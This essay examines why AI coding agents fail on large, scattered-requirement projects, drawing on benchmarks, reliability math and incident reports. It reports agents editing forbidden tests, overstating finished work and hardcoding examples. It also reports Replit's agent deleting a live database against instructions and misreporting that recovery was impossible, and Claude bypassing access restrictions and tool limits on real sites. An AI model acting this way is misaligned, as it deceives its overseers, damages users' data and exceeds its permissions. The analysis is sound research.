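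Better reasoning can't supply the sensor's maximum delay, but it can show that the number is needed, because a careful attempt to prove the 10-second rule has to include some limit on that delay. An AI that notices this can ask an engineer or request a measurement. If the AI just sets the delay to zero, the proof is easier, but it won't reveal that the limit is missing.

Some requirements must therefore come from outside the AI, as the specification view holds, but that view underestimates how many can be found in code or documents. With good tools, AI can now recover many of these, though it may mistake a bug for a requirement when the code is the only evidence. When only people or equipment can supply a fact, the outcome depends mainly on whether the AI asks or makes an assumption, and none of these studies measured how often it does either.

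## Coding agents on long assignments with scattered requirements

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests whether coding agents ask or guess when only a colleague knows a requirement. The benchmark has 101 programming assignments, each based on a different open-source project. In each assignment, the agent joins a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. Each colleague knows only part of what the agent needs, and some of the evidence conflicts.

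*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes assignments in which a coding agent starts with a handoff note of about 200 words and has eight hours to work. The agent can read a project board, documents, chat logs and old code changes, and it can message its colleagues, about six of whom typically hold the requirements that matter. It has to resolve the contradictions, write and test the code, and leave a note on what it finished. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files on average.

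### Eight complete assignments out of 101

Hidden tests determine the score. *Fail-to-pass tests* check the new features, so they fail on the old code and should pass on the new. Antipov (2026) explains in *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны. ИИ-программисты провалили более 90% рабочих задач* that an assignment counts as complete only if the agent meets every requirement and breaks nothing that already worked. An agent that misses one requirement therefore gets the same result on this measure as one that misses ten.

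| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one.

Some of the gap between 63% and 8% arises because an agent must pass every test to finish an assignment. If an assignment had six tests and an agent passed each one independently with probability 0.63, it would pass all six only 6% of the time (0.63⁶). Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports similar results from the payments company Stripe. Agents building payment integrations scored 78.1% on average, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check. If there were five independent checks, each passed with probability 0.781, an agent would pass all five 29% of the time (0.781⁵).

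But a 3,000-line assignment may well have more than six tests. With 20 tests per assignment and independent failures, an agent would complete about one assignment in 10,000, so eight completions out of 101 would mean that the failures cluster. The agent would pass every test on some assignments and fail many on others, much as Ye and colleagues found unproved specifications in groups.

GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving also repeated the same assignments with every requirement written down at the start, which is close to a direct test of the specification view. GPT-6 Astra's share of passed tests rose to nearly 79%, so listing the requirements removed about 43% of its failures (16 of 37 percentage points). If each assignment depended on six independent tests, completions should have risen from about 6 to about 25 (0.79⁶ is 24%), but GPT-6 Astra completed only eight.

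So written requirements prevented many individual failures without getting any more assignments finished. This counts against the view that collecting the requirements in one place removes most failures. One possible reason is that most assignments contain at least one requirement that is too hard to meet or too easy to overlook, even in a complete list. Another is that some hidden tests check details that the list doesn't specify, which would be a fault in the benchmark. Examining the last failing tests in the assignments that agents nearly finished could show which explanation is right.

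### Questions without a follow-up

On average, Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible, yet it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that it often didn't follow up after a colleague asked it to wait. This happened in 153 of 450 cases, although, as Antipov notes, it still had hours left.

Suppose the agent working on the gas alarm asks how much wear the sensor can take, and the cache's programmer promises to find out. If the agent then finishes the job without an answer, it has to guess the number, even though it did the difficult part by noticing that the number mattered.

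Cornelißen reports that 56% of the failed tests that could be linked to a requirement concerned one that Opus 5.5 already knew. The other 44% is close to the 43% of failures that disappeared when GPT-6 Astra received the full list of requirements. The figures come from different models, and an AI classified Opus 5.5's failures, but both suggest that a little over half the failures were not caused by missing requirements.

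The agent's own reports were also unreliable. Opus 5.5 listed 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them failed their tests, or about two and a half per assignment. In one project it declared the work finished while its notes still listed eight open tasks. Agents also changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that explicitly forbade changing existing tests, which is a form of reward hacking.

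A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played all the colleagues. Real colleagues might remind an agent of an unanswered question, or they might be slower and vaguer. So although the experiment shows that an agent can ask the right person and still not get the answer, even with time left, it doesn't show how often agents would fail in a real company.

### Scattered work that agents do finish

Scattered information doesn't always lead to such low completion rates. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes 56 simulated companies where an agent works a nine-hour day with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 colleagues. New events arrive during the day, and the agent must rely on colleagues for some parts of a shared project. A workday counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and takes no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon solved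 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

The contrast with SWE-CoWork suggests that both the amount of software to build and the number of places where requirements are hidden matter. The models also differ, so some of the contrast may reflect how good Fable 5.2 is. The wide gap between the leaders and most other models fits the prediction that long assignments will become manageable within a few generations. But an agent with a 69.6% chance of a faultless day would have only a 16% chance of five faultless days in a row, if the days were independent.

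Other benchmarks isolate the problem of keeping several components consistent. *CrossSWE* (2026), for example, uses tasks that need changes in two or more *repositories* (separately stored codebases). When a task has two repositories, the tests must fail if only one has its correct change and pass if both do. The gas alarm could be repaired with a similar pair of changes, in which the cache attaches a time to each reading and the alarm treats any reading older than 10 seconds as a fault. Neither change would work alone, because the alarm would either ignore the time or have no time to check. The best model solved 58.48% of the CrossSWE tasks, and the most common type of failure, at 44.2%, was making changes that didn't fit together.

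Giving each component to a separate agent doesn't avoid the problem. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents each built one of two features that could conflict, and their success rate was on average 30% lower than when one agent built both. The agents sent vague or badly timed messages, broke commitments, and misjudged what the other was doing. The models tested date from January 2026 or earlier, so current ones may coordinate better.

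Scores on public projects may also overstate the models' ability, since training data can include the code and its later fixes. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) avoids this by using ten tasks from private company codebases, such as getting billing right or moving customers to a new system. Fable 5.1 had the highest score in September, at 38.8%. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a model can't have learned each company's own rules and coding conventions in advance.

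### What a passing test leaves out

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether work that passes known tests also succeeds on new ones. Coding agents built or improved programs that use a language model for a recurring job, such as translating scientific papers. For the ten tasks that started from an empty folder, the agent received a written requirement and two example cases, and it could run its program on the examples and see the scores. The researchers then froze the program and ran it on six new cases.

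In 11 of the 50 builds, the program scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but those 11 programs averaged 9.9 on the new cases. One of them had the two examples written into its code. Wang and colleagues then repeated all ten tasks with 2.5 times as much time per case, but the gap remained. Across the ten tasks, the programs averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the new cases.

Missing information doesn't explain the drop, because the written requirement covered everything the new cases tested. Reading the code would not have helped much in spotting the failures. Excluding the weakest coding agent, an AI reviewer gave the code an average score of 44.2 for programs that scored zero on the new cases and 45.8 for the rest. Two extra examples did not improve results. The score on one task rose from 39.2 to 48.9 when the agent was told to write its own tests, but that is within the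 normal variation between builds.

Only three builds scored above 50 on the new cases, two on proving theorems and one on repairing bugs in code. In both tasks, a program can usually check its own answers, which fits the idea that AI does best where a check is available. But other agents scored zero on the same two tasks, so a good check wasn't enough by itself. The coding agents in the main comparison were GPT-5.6 Sol and weaker models, and AI judges did most of the grading.

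Human reviewers also find faults that tests miss. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested a coding agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The agent's changes passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but METR judged that none of the changes it reviewed was ready to merge, even those that had passed. The changes had too few tests of their own, poor documentation, bad formatting or other quality problems.

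That model is very old now, and later results are better. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

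A maintainer may reject code that is correct and safe because it is badly formatted. But some conventions reflect requirements that nobody wrote down, such as astropy's custom that code for a new file format should write the format as well as read it. A reviewer who enforces these conventions may catch a real omission.

One coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. This is a serious fault because people expect a database to keep their data. A test that writes a record and immediately reads it back can miss the fault, because the record may still be in the computer's memory. To catch it, a test has to restart the database between the write and the read. Somebody has to think of adding that test, since an agent whose goal is speed has no reason to add it by itself.

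### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose an assignment takes *n* steps, each step goes right with probability *p*, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result. The chance of success is *p*^*n*. With *p* = 0.99 and 100 steps, the chance is about 37%.

Agents can catch mistakes, though. If checks catch a share *c* of the errors and the agent repairs them, the chance of success becomes

(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))^*n*.

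With *p* = 0.99, this gives:

| Share of errors caught | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Catching 90% of errors lets the agent work for ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. A proof checker catches every invalid step, so *c*, the fraction of errors caught, is effectively 1, and a proof's length hardly affects the chance of success. This is why an agent can write a proof of hundreds of thousands of lines and still lose track of the requirements in a far smaller software assignment.

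Scattered assumptions lower *c* because the usual checks don't cover them. Suppose the compiler and the tests catch 90% of ordinary errors but none that involve an assumption in another component. If a quarter of all errors are of that kind, *c* falls to 67.5%, and the success rate over 100 steps drops from 90% to 72%. Catching every ordinary error would raise the success rate only to 78%. To do better, the team would need a check that covers the components together.

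The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is often false because an early mistake can make later ones more likely. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) reports that quality problems accumulate as agents keep extending their own code. The formula also assumes that any uncorrected mistake is fatal, which is too strict for most software, since a flaw like a misaligned button doesn't prevent a payment.

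### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to time in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In Ord's model, the agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those that a human expert would need. Statisticians call this a *constant hazard*. Success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

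*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and *T*₅₀, which METR calls the *50% time horizon*, is the length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also estimates 80% horizons.

If a model's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. A model that completes half of all 12-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks that take 3.9 hours and 99% of tasks that take about 10 minutes.

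METR's own estimates don't assume constant hazard. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, so its data can contradict Ord's model. METR's original estimates for two models from November 2025 do so:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon under constant hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 32 min | 52 min |
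| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min |

Both models failed on short tasks more often than a constant hazard would predict. The estimates are rough, and the 95% range for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under 2 hours to over 20. METR later revised its task set, and the new estimates mostly stayed within the old ranges (METR, 2026). According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR also found that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so newer models aren't closing the gap between the two horizons.

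A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce this pattern even if the hazard were constant within every task. Suppose the agent's success rate halves with every additional hour of task length for half the tasks, and with every additional 16 hours for the rest. The overall 50% horizon is then about 3 hours. A single constant hazard with the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 58 minutes, but the mixture's is 40 minutes because the agent fails many of the hard tasks early.

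Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found another departure from Ord's constant-hazard model. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30, whereas the model would predict success rates of 95% and 50% for an AI with a 50% horizon of 30 minutes. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Ord's model is therefore useful for showing how quickly reliability can decline, but its exact figures are unreliable.

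Long tasks are also the hardest to measure. Metavert reports that METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 to 12.0 hours after METR corrected a calculation error. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. As of October 2026, Metavert's table of both horizons included no leading model newer than Opus 4.6.

In a later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly at tasks with automatic checks but were weaker where success depended on judgement. When METR had models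 design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

Real work seems to be harder still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam is arguing against forecasts of very fast progress, and he extrapolated the METR horizons from general capability scores instead of using direct measurements. The exact ratios therefore deserve little weight, but such a large difference is hard to explain by measurement error alone.

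### Components that undo each other's work

Errors can also become more likely at each step as a system grows, because more of its parts affect each other. Sileo and Kachler (2026), in *CordisBench*, studied this with plugins, small components that a program can start and stop while it runs. Their simplest example has two plugins that change the same setting:

1. The setting is NORMAL. Plugin A starts, remembers NORMAL, and changes the setting to FAST.
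2. Plugin B starts, remembers FAST, and changes the setting to SAFE.
3. When a plugin stops, it restores the value it remembered.

If B stops first, the setting goes back to FAST and then to NORMAL, as it should. But if A stops first, the setting changes to NORMAL and then to FAST, and stays there after both plugins are gone. Each plugin's cleanup is correct on its own, so the fault, like the gas alarm's, appears only when the two are combined, and only when A stops first. Four plugins can stop in 24 different orders, and eight can stop in 40,320.

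Sileo and Kachler tested three smaller, cheaper models on problems where between 2 and 32 interactions affected the answer. GPT-5.6 Luna remained very good at identifying which components a change would affect. But on the abstract version of the test, its score for working out which outcomes were possible fell from 91.7% with 2 interactions to 14.1% with 32.

With 16 interactions, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy in predicting the final settings of real plugins rose from 31.2% without reasoning to 85.4% at medium effort, and its success at choosing which plugins to stop in advance rose from 0% to 50%. Medium effort used nearly 3,000 tokens of reasoning per question. An ordinary program calculated the right outcome for all 528 questions about real plugins, so AI isn't needed to predict outcomes when a system's dependencies are described precisely.

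This supports part of the case for transfer, because a model that reasons more handles interactions better. Leading models would probably do better than these three, and the test didn't allow tools or trial runs. But the test was easier than real work in one way, because every question stated all the relevant dependencies. In a plant or a payment network, someone first has to discover that two components change the same setting.

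### A compiler with another compiler to check it

Agents can finish very large projects when a strong check is available from the start. In February 2026, Anthropic published Nicholas Carlini's account of having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler together. They produced about 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most standard test suites.

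The agents had tests to work from, but Linux is one huge program, so when they tried to compile it, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A script compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the result worked, the files Claude's compiler had handled were fine. If it didn't, the script could switch some of them back to GCC and try again. With one bad file among 1,000, halving the number of possible files each time would find it in about 10 tries. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

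The project had almost everything that the SWE-CoWork assignments lacked. C has a written standard, the tests already existed, and GCC could supply the right behaviour for cases that nobody had thought to test. The formula's *c* was therefore very high. Carlini still spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' working environment, so human engineering contributed to the agents' success.

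The compiler still relied on GCC to compile a small part of the code that starts Linux on x86 processors. Its output ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Tests also can't show that a compiler is free of errors, as Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr demonstrated when they found bugs in every compiler they examined.

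Few projects have anything like GCC to check their output against. A plant that orders a new gas alarm, for example, has no older alarm known to respond correctly to every leak. Its engineers would have to work out the right response to each test themselves, and decide how old a reading can be and still be safe to use.

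## What incident reports show about failures in use

The gas alarm example is invented, but real systems have failed in the same way for decades. Official inquiries into some of those failures show in detail how scattered assumptions cause accidents even when people write all the code. Reports about AI agents are newer, shorter and often disputed, and most describe other kinds of failure.

It helps to sort incidents by cause:

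- An *unstated assumption* is a fact that a component depends on but that nobody recorded where its developers or testers would see it.
- With an *ignored instruction*, a rule existed and whoever did the work didn't follow it.
- With *excessive permissions*, a person or program could do damage that the job never required.
- A *plain coding error* is a mistake that someone could find by examining the component and its own specification.

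An incident can have more than one cause, but only causes that involve unstated assumptions directly support the claim that large systems are hard because their assumptions are scattered.

### A rocket that flew too fast for its software

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a single number:

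1. The rocket had two identical units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and one as a backup. Their software was almost the same as on the older Ariane 4.
2. One part of that software aligned the unit before launch but kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this let engineers restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 didn't need it.
3. The alignment software calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds after engine ignition the number became too large.
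4. The backup unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.
5. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the air tore the rocket apart.

Engineers had assumed that the number would stay small. They had found seven variables that could cause the same kind of error, but protected only four to limit the computer's workload. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true of the velocity number on Ariane 4. Partners at several contractual levels agreed to the decision, but the Board found no justification for it in the source code, and the volume of documentation hid it from outside reviewers. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane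 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

Testers checked the unit under harsher physical conditions than Ariane 5 would produce, but never with Ariane 5's trajectory, because the specification didn't include it. Simulations of the whole flight included the trajectory but used a software stand-in for the unit. The project team had planned to connect the real electronics but decided against it in 1992, partly because the unit was supposed to be fully qualified already. The Board concluded that simulations with the real unit could have detected the problem. The gas alarm's tests had the same gap, since their stand-in for the cache supplied readings with no age.

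A proof could have helped too, depending on what it assumed. To show that the conversion was safe, someone would have had to prove that the number stayed between −32,768 and 32,767 while the alignment software ran. That would have required someone to supply a limit on the rocket's horizontal velocity. A limit taken from Ariane 5's trajectory would have exposed the fault, but with one taken from Ariane 4's, the proof would have been valid and the rocket would still have broken up.

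### A requirement in writing that nobody enforced

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999 because two programs used different units. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains that the spacecraft often fired small thrusters to slow its spinning flywheels. Software on the ground calculated the effect of each firing in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software read the results as newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' model included only about 22% of each firing's effect.

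After the last course correction, navigators expected the orbiter to pass 226 km above Mars. Over the next week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The actual altitude was about 57 km, below the 80 km minimum the orbiter needed to survive.

The navigators assumed that the numbers were metric, as the interface specification required. The main cause was therefore an ignored instruction, which writing requirements down doesn't prevent. NASA found that developers hadn't used the specification properly in testing, and that nobody seemed to have tested the ground software end to end. A file of numbers without units looks the same in either unit, just as a gas reading without a timestamp looks current.

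However, the navigators lacked some of the facts that would have helped them notice the error. The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than they expected, because sunlight pushed unevenly on the spacecraft's single solar array. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft daily to cancel this effect, then dropped the plan without telling the navigators. The spacecraft's software calculated the firings correctly in metric units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn this until long after launch. An early comparison might have revealed the mistake.

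The navigators noticed something was wrong with the data in April 1999, within about a week of starting to use the files. They tried to resolve it by email instead of through the formal process for reporting problems. The size of the error was also hard to see from Earth, because the tracking method measured movement directly towards or away from Earth and most of the thrust was at right angles to that.

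### How common these causes are

Two famous accidents can't show what usually goes wrong. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) covers 387 software errors from two other spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Of these, 209 had potentially significant or catastrophic effects, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. In about half of the 209, the software had the required function but performed it incorrectly. In others, the software lacked a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data was reasonable, or used a wrong limit.

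For each error, Lutz looked for the human mistake behind the fault and then the weakness in the development process behind the mistake. The main human cause of faults inside components was misunderstood requirements, and in nearly half of those cases a requirement was missing. Faults at the interfaces between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams rather than within them. For example, hardware engineers hadn't documented everything they knew about their equipment, so programmers made wrong assumptions about it. Tests based on the same incomplete information would have passed. Errors that didn't threaten safety more often came from the design phase.

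Lutz included only errors found during integration and system testing. Earlier tests had presumably removed many plain coding errors, so the study probably overstates the role of requirements among all software errors. But it's a good guide to the errors that component tests miss. It also shows that people can find assumptions scattered across components before launch if they test the components together.

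NASA (2013) also reports that one group of its engineers examined 130 root causes of problems and found that most came from a poor understanding of what a function or interface required, not from coding errors. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, found that spacecraft teams keep learning about requirements after the software is in use. If so, even a complete list of the requirements known at launch would leave some out.

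The broadest survey, Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. Some code was missing in 40% of them, usually because nobody had foreseen the situation or written the requirement. Only 16% were traditional programming errors. In 85% the software produced wrong output instead of stopping, which makes a failure harder to detect.

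These categories don't match the question here very well. Prokop's table lists Ariane 5 as a programming error and Mars Climate Orbiter as a data error, so neither counts towards the 40%, although both involved a wrong belief about another part of the system. The labels also rest on the judgement of the NASA teams that chose the cases. The survey has one fairly clear result relevant to formal verification. None of the 55 incidents came from a compiler, a programming language or an operating system, so the protection against compiler bugs that comes from a proof about a compiled program wouldn't have prevented any of them.

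### Outages at large companies

In October 2025 a failure of DynamoDB, a database service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), spread to many other services. Amazon's account describes a fault much like the gas alarm's. Several copies of a program updated the list of network addresses that customers' software uses to reach the database. One copy checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but was then delayed. Meanwhile another copy installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The delayed copy then replaced the newer list with its own, relying on the outdated check. The clean-up deleted that list because it was old, leaving the database with no addresses.

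Each step made sense by itself, but the steps relied on an unstated assumption that a check would still be true when the program acted on it. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, stresses that the published cause was a defect in automation, not AI-written code, and warns that blaming AI for every outage hides the real mechanisms.

That warning was useful in November 2026, when several large American organisations had outages within a few days. Hanna and Muldowney's *Why is Everything Breaking?* puts the number of workers affected by Microsoft's outage at 430 million. Almost immediately afterwards, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded all flights in the United States for several hours.

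Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, summarises Microsoft's initial report on an outage. In July, Microsoft installed a fix on the servers that handle incoming traffic for its office software. The fix had a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load, but nobody noticed for more than three months because that load didn't occur. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. Woodruff accepts this and concludes that people built the failed systems in the traditional way. But Microsoft's statement doesn't settle whether an AI helped write the July fix. Breck-McKye (2026), in *Software is breaking down at a systemic level*, points out that companies such as Microsoft don't disclose whether they built their broken systems with AI.

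*Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related* (Allen, 2026) presents the view that companies are breaking their systems by replacing veteran developers with AI-generated code. That can't explain all of the outages, since officials eventually attributed the FAA outage to a newly installed fibre-optic cable.

The other explanation is that AI has become very good at finding security flaws, and companies have damaged their systems by rushing to fix them. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes reports that banks and the National Security Agency hold this view. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that some of these patches caused failures. Finding a flaw can be close to a compact task, because one working attack proves that the flaw exists, but the patch must not break anything that depends on the old behaviour, which makes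 repair a large-system task. If this explanation is right, AI's progress in finding flaws has left people with more repairs to do in a hurry.

An earlier Amazon case involved an AI agent directly. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had deleted and recreated an environment it was working on, which interrupted one AWS service for 13 hours in December 2025. Amazon disputed the newspaper's interpretation, blaming an engineer's misconfigured permissions and arguing that any tool, or a person typing commands, could have done the same. Both accounts could be true, because the permissions made the damage possible but an experienced engineer might not have chosen to delete the environment.

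### Agents that got around a limit

The best-known case of an AI agent destroying data happened in July 2025, when the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. Although Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, it ran a command that erased the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he was able to recover it.

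Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable, so the two sides agree on the main facts. Replit then began separating development databases from live ones automatically, and announced a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything. The agent had its instruction in the same conversation, so collecting scattered requirements in one document would not have helped. The failure combined an ignored instruction with excessive permissions, and separating the databases would have helped even if the agent had still ignored the instruction.

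In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have submitted, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its tool for reading web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and withheld many details to protect the organisations involved.

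In one case described in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a local police department a message offering information it didn't have about a homicide. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

These look mostly like ignored restrictions, made possible by access to the live internet. But an agent that runs into a limit in one of its tools may not know whether the limit is a security rule or a technical shortcoming, and if it is a shortcoming, the user might want a workaround. If nobody had told Claude which it was, the cause would be closer to an unstated assumption. Anthropic's categories are too broad to show which cause applies.

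Better reasoning doesn't obviously make this kind of failure rarer. Finding a way around a restriction takes some skill, so a stronger model might find more workarounds. Whether it uses them depends on how its developers trained it and what its instructions permit.

In an incident disclosed in July 2026, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a supposedly contained security test connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

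| Incident | Main cause | Part played by AI in published accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Unstated assumption | None |
| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | Ignored instruction | None |
| Replit, July 2025 | Ignored instruction, excessive permissions | An agent deleted the data |
| DynamoDB, October 2025 | Unstated assumption | None reported |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Excessive permissions (Amazon's account) | An agent deleted the environment |
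| Anthropic's security tests, disclosed July 2026 | Unstated assumption | Models reached real systems, but people had left the connection open |
| Claude on real websites, disclosed October 2026 | Ignored restrictions, excessive permissions | Claude took the actions |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Coding error | None, according to Microsoft |

In the three cases caused by an unstated assumption, the published accounts attribute the assumption to people or to conventional automation. None of these incidents clearly shows an AI writing a component that failed because of a fact recorded elsewhere. The Replit and website cases better fit a different prediction, that AI will keep failing in unfamiliar situations even where a rule exists. Benchmarks such as SWE-CoWork and CrossSWE are stronger evidence about scattered assumptions in AI-written code than any incident in this table.

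### Missing denominators

Incident reports are a poor sample of failures. An outage that stops flights gets a public explanation, but smaller errors such as a wrong invoice may never get one. Reporters are also more likely to cover a deleted database if an AI deleted it, and AI developers choose which of their own tests to describe. Faults that nothing has triggered yet don't appear in the reports. The software that caused Ariane 5's failure had worked on Ariane 4, and Microsoft's bug went unnoticed for three months.

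Even a complete list of failures would not be enough to calculate a failure rate, which also requires the number of changes or hours of use. Suppose a company traces 60 of its 100 outages to AI-written changes. If AI wrote 80% of all changes, human-written changes caused 2.7 times as many outages per change as AI-written ones (40/20 against 60/80). If AI wrote only 30%, the same outages would mean that AI-written changes caused 3.5 times as many per change as human-written ones (60/30 against 40/70). Companies rarely publish the share of changes that AI wrote, though it is possible to publish such figures, as Waymo does when it reports its driverless cars' mileage alongside a human comparison.

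The same problem affects surveys. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. But a company that makes 1,600 changes has an 80% chance of at least one outage even if each change has only a 0.1% chance of causing one (1 − 0.999^1,600). The figure for outages from human-written code might well be higher.

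A few studies compare AI with people, but not on failures in use. In December 2025 the code-review company CodeRabbit examined 470 proposed changes to open-source projects. It found an average of 10.8 problems in changes written with AI and 6.5 in those apparently written by people alone. CodeRabbit identified the problems with its own software, which it sells to customers concerned about such problems. Many of the problems concerned readability or style, and reviewers may have caught the serious ones before anyone used the code. The AI models used to write the changes are also now a year old.

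Google's DORA research programme surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers in 2025 and found that greater use of AI was associated with faster but less stable software delivery. This evidence is closer to failures in use, but the survey compares organisations rather than individual software changes, so teams that adopted AI early may already have been taking more risks.

To compare AI and people fairly, researchers would need to assign similar code changes to each at random, review them all the same way, and track them long enough to see what breaks. Without random assignment, people might keep the most dangerous changes for themselves and so look less reliable. If human-written changes cause an outage 0.1% of the time and AI-written ones 0.2%, researchers would need about 23,500 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. One software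 team is unlikely to make that many, but a large company that kept good records could run the study.

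## What safety-critical use requires as evidence

Benchmarks and incident reports can show that AI-written software fails, but neither gives a failure rate for a particular plant or aircraft. The evidence that could establish that rate depends on whether the AI helps build the system or operates it.

If an AI writes the code for the gas alarm, it produces a fixed program that engineers can read, test and prove things about before anyone installs it. The evidence has to show whether this program contains a fault, not how often the AI makes mistakes. If an AI instead watches the readings and decides when to sound the siren, every decision is new, so the evidence has to cover how the AI behaves in all the situations it will meet. A coding agent that can change a running system, as Amazon's Kiro could, does both jobs and needs both kinds of evidence.

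### How much a perfect test score proves

Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability *q*. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *q*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*qn*), which falls to 5% when *qn* is about 3. So after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

A perfect score on 500 tasks is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, or one task in 167. This bound assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they notice only half of failures, the bound doubles to 1.2%.

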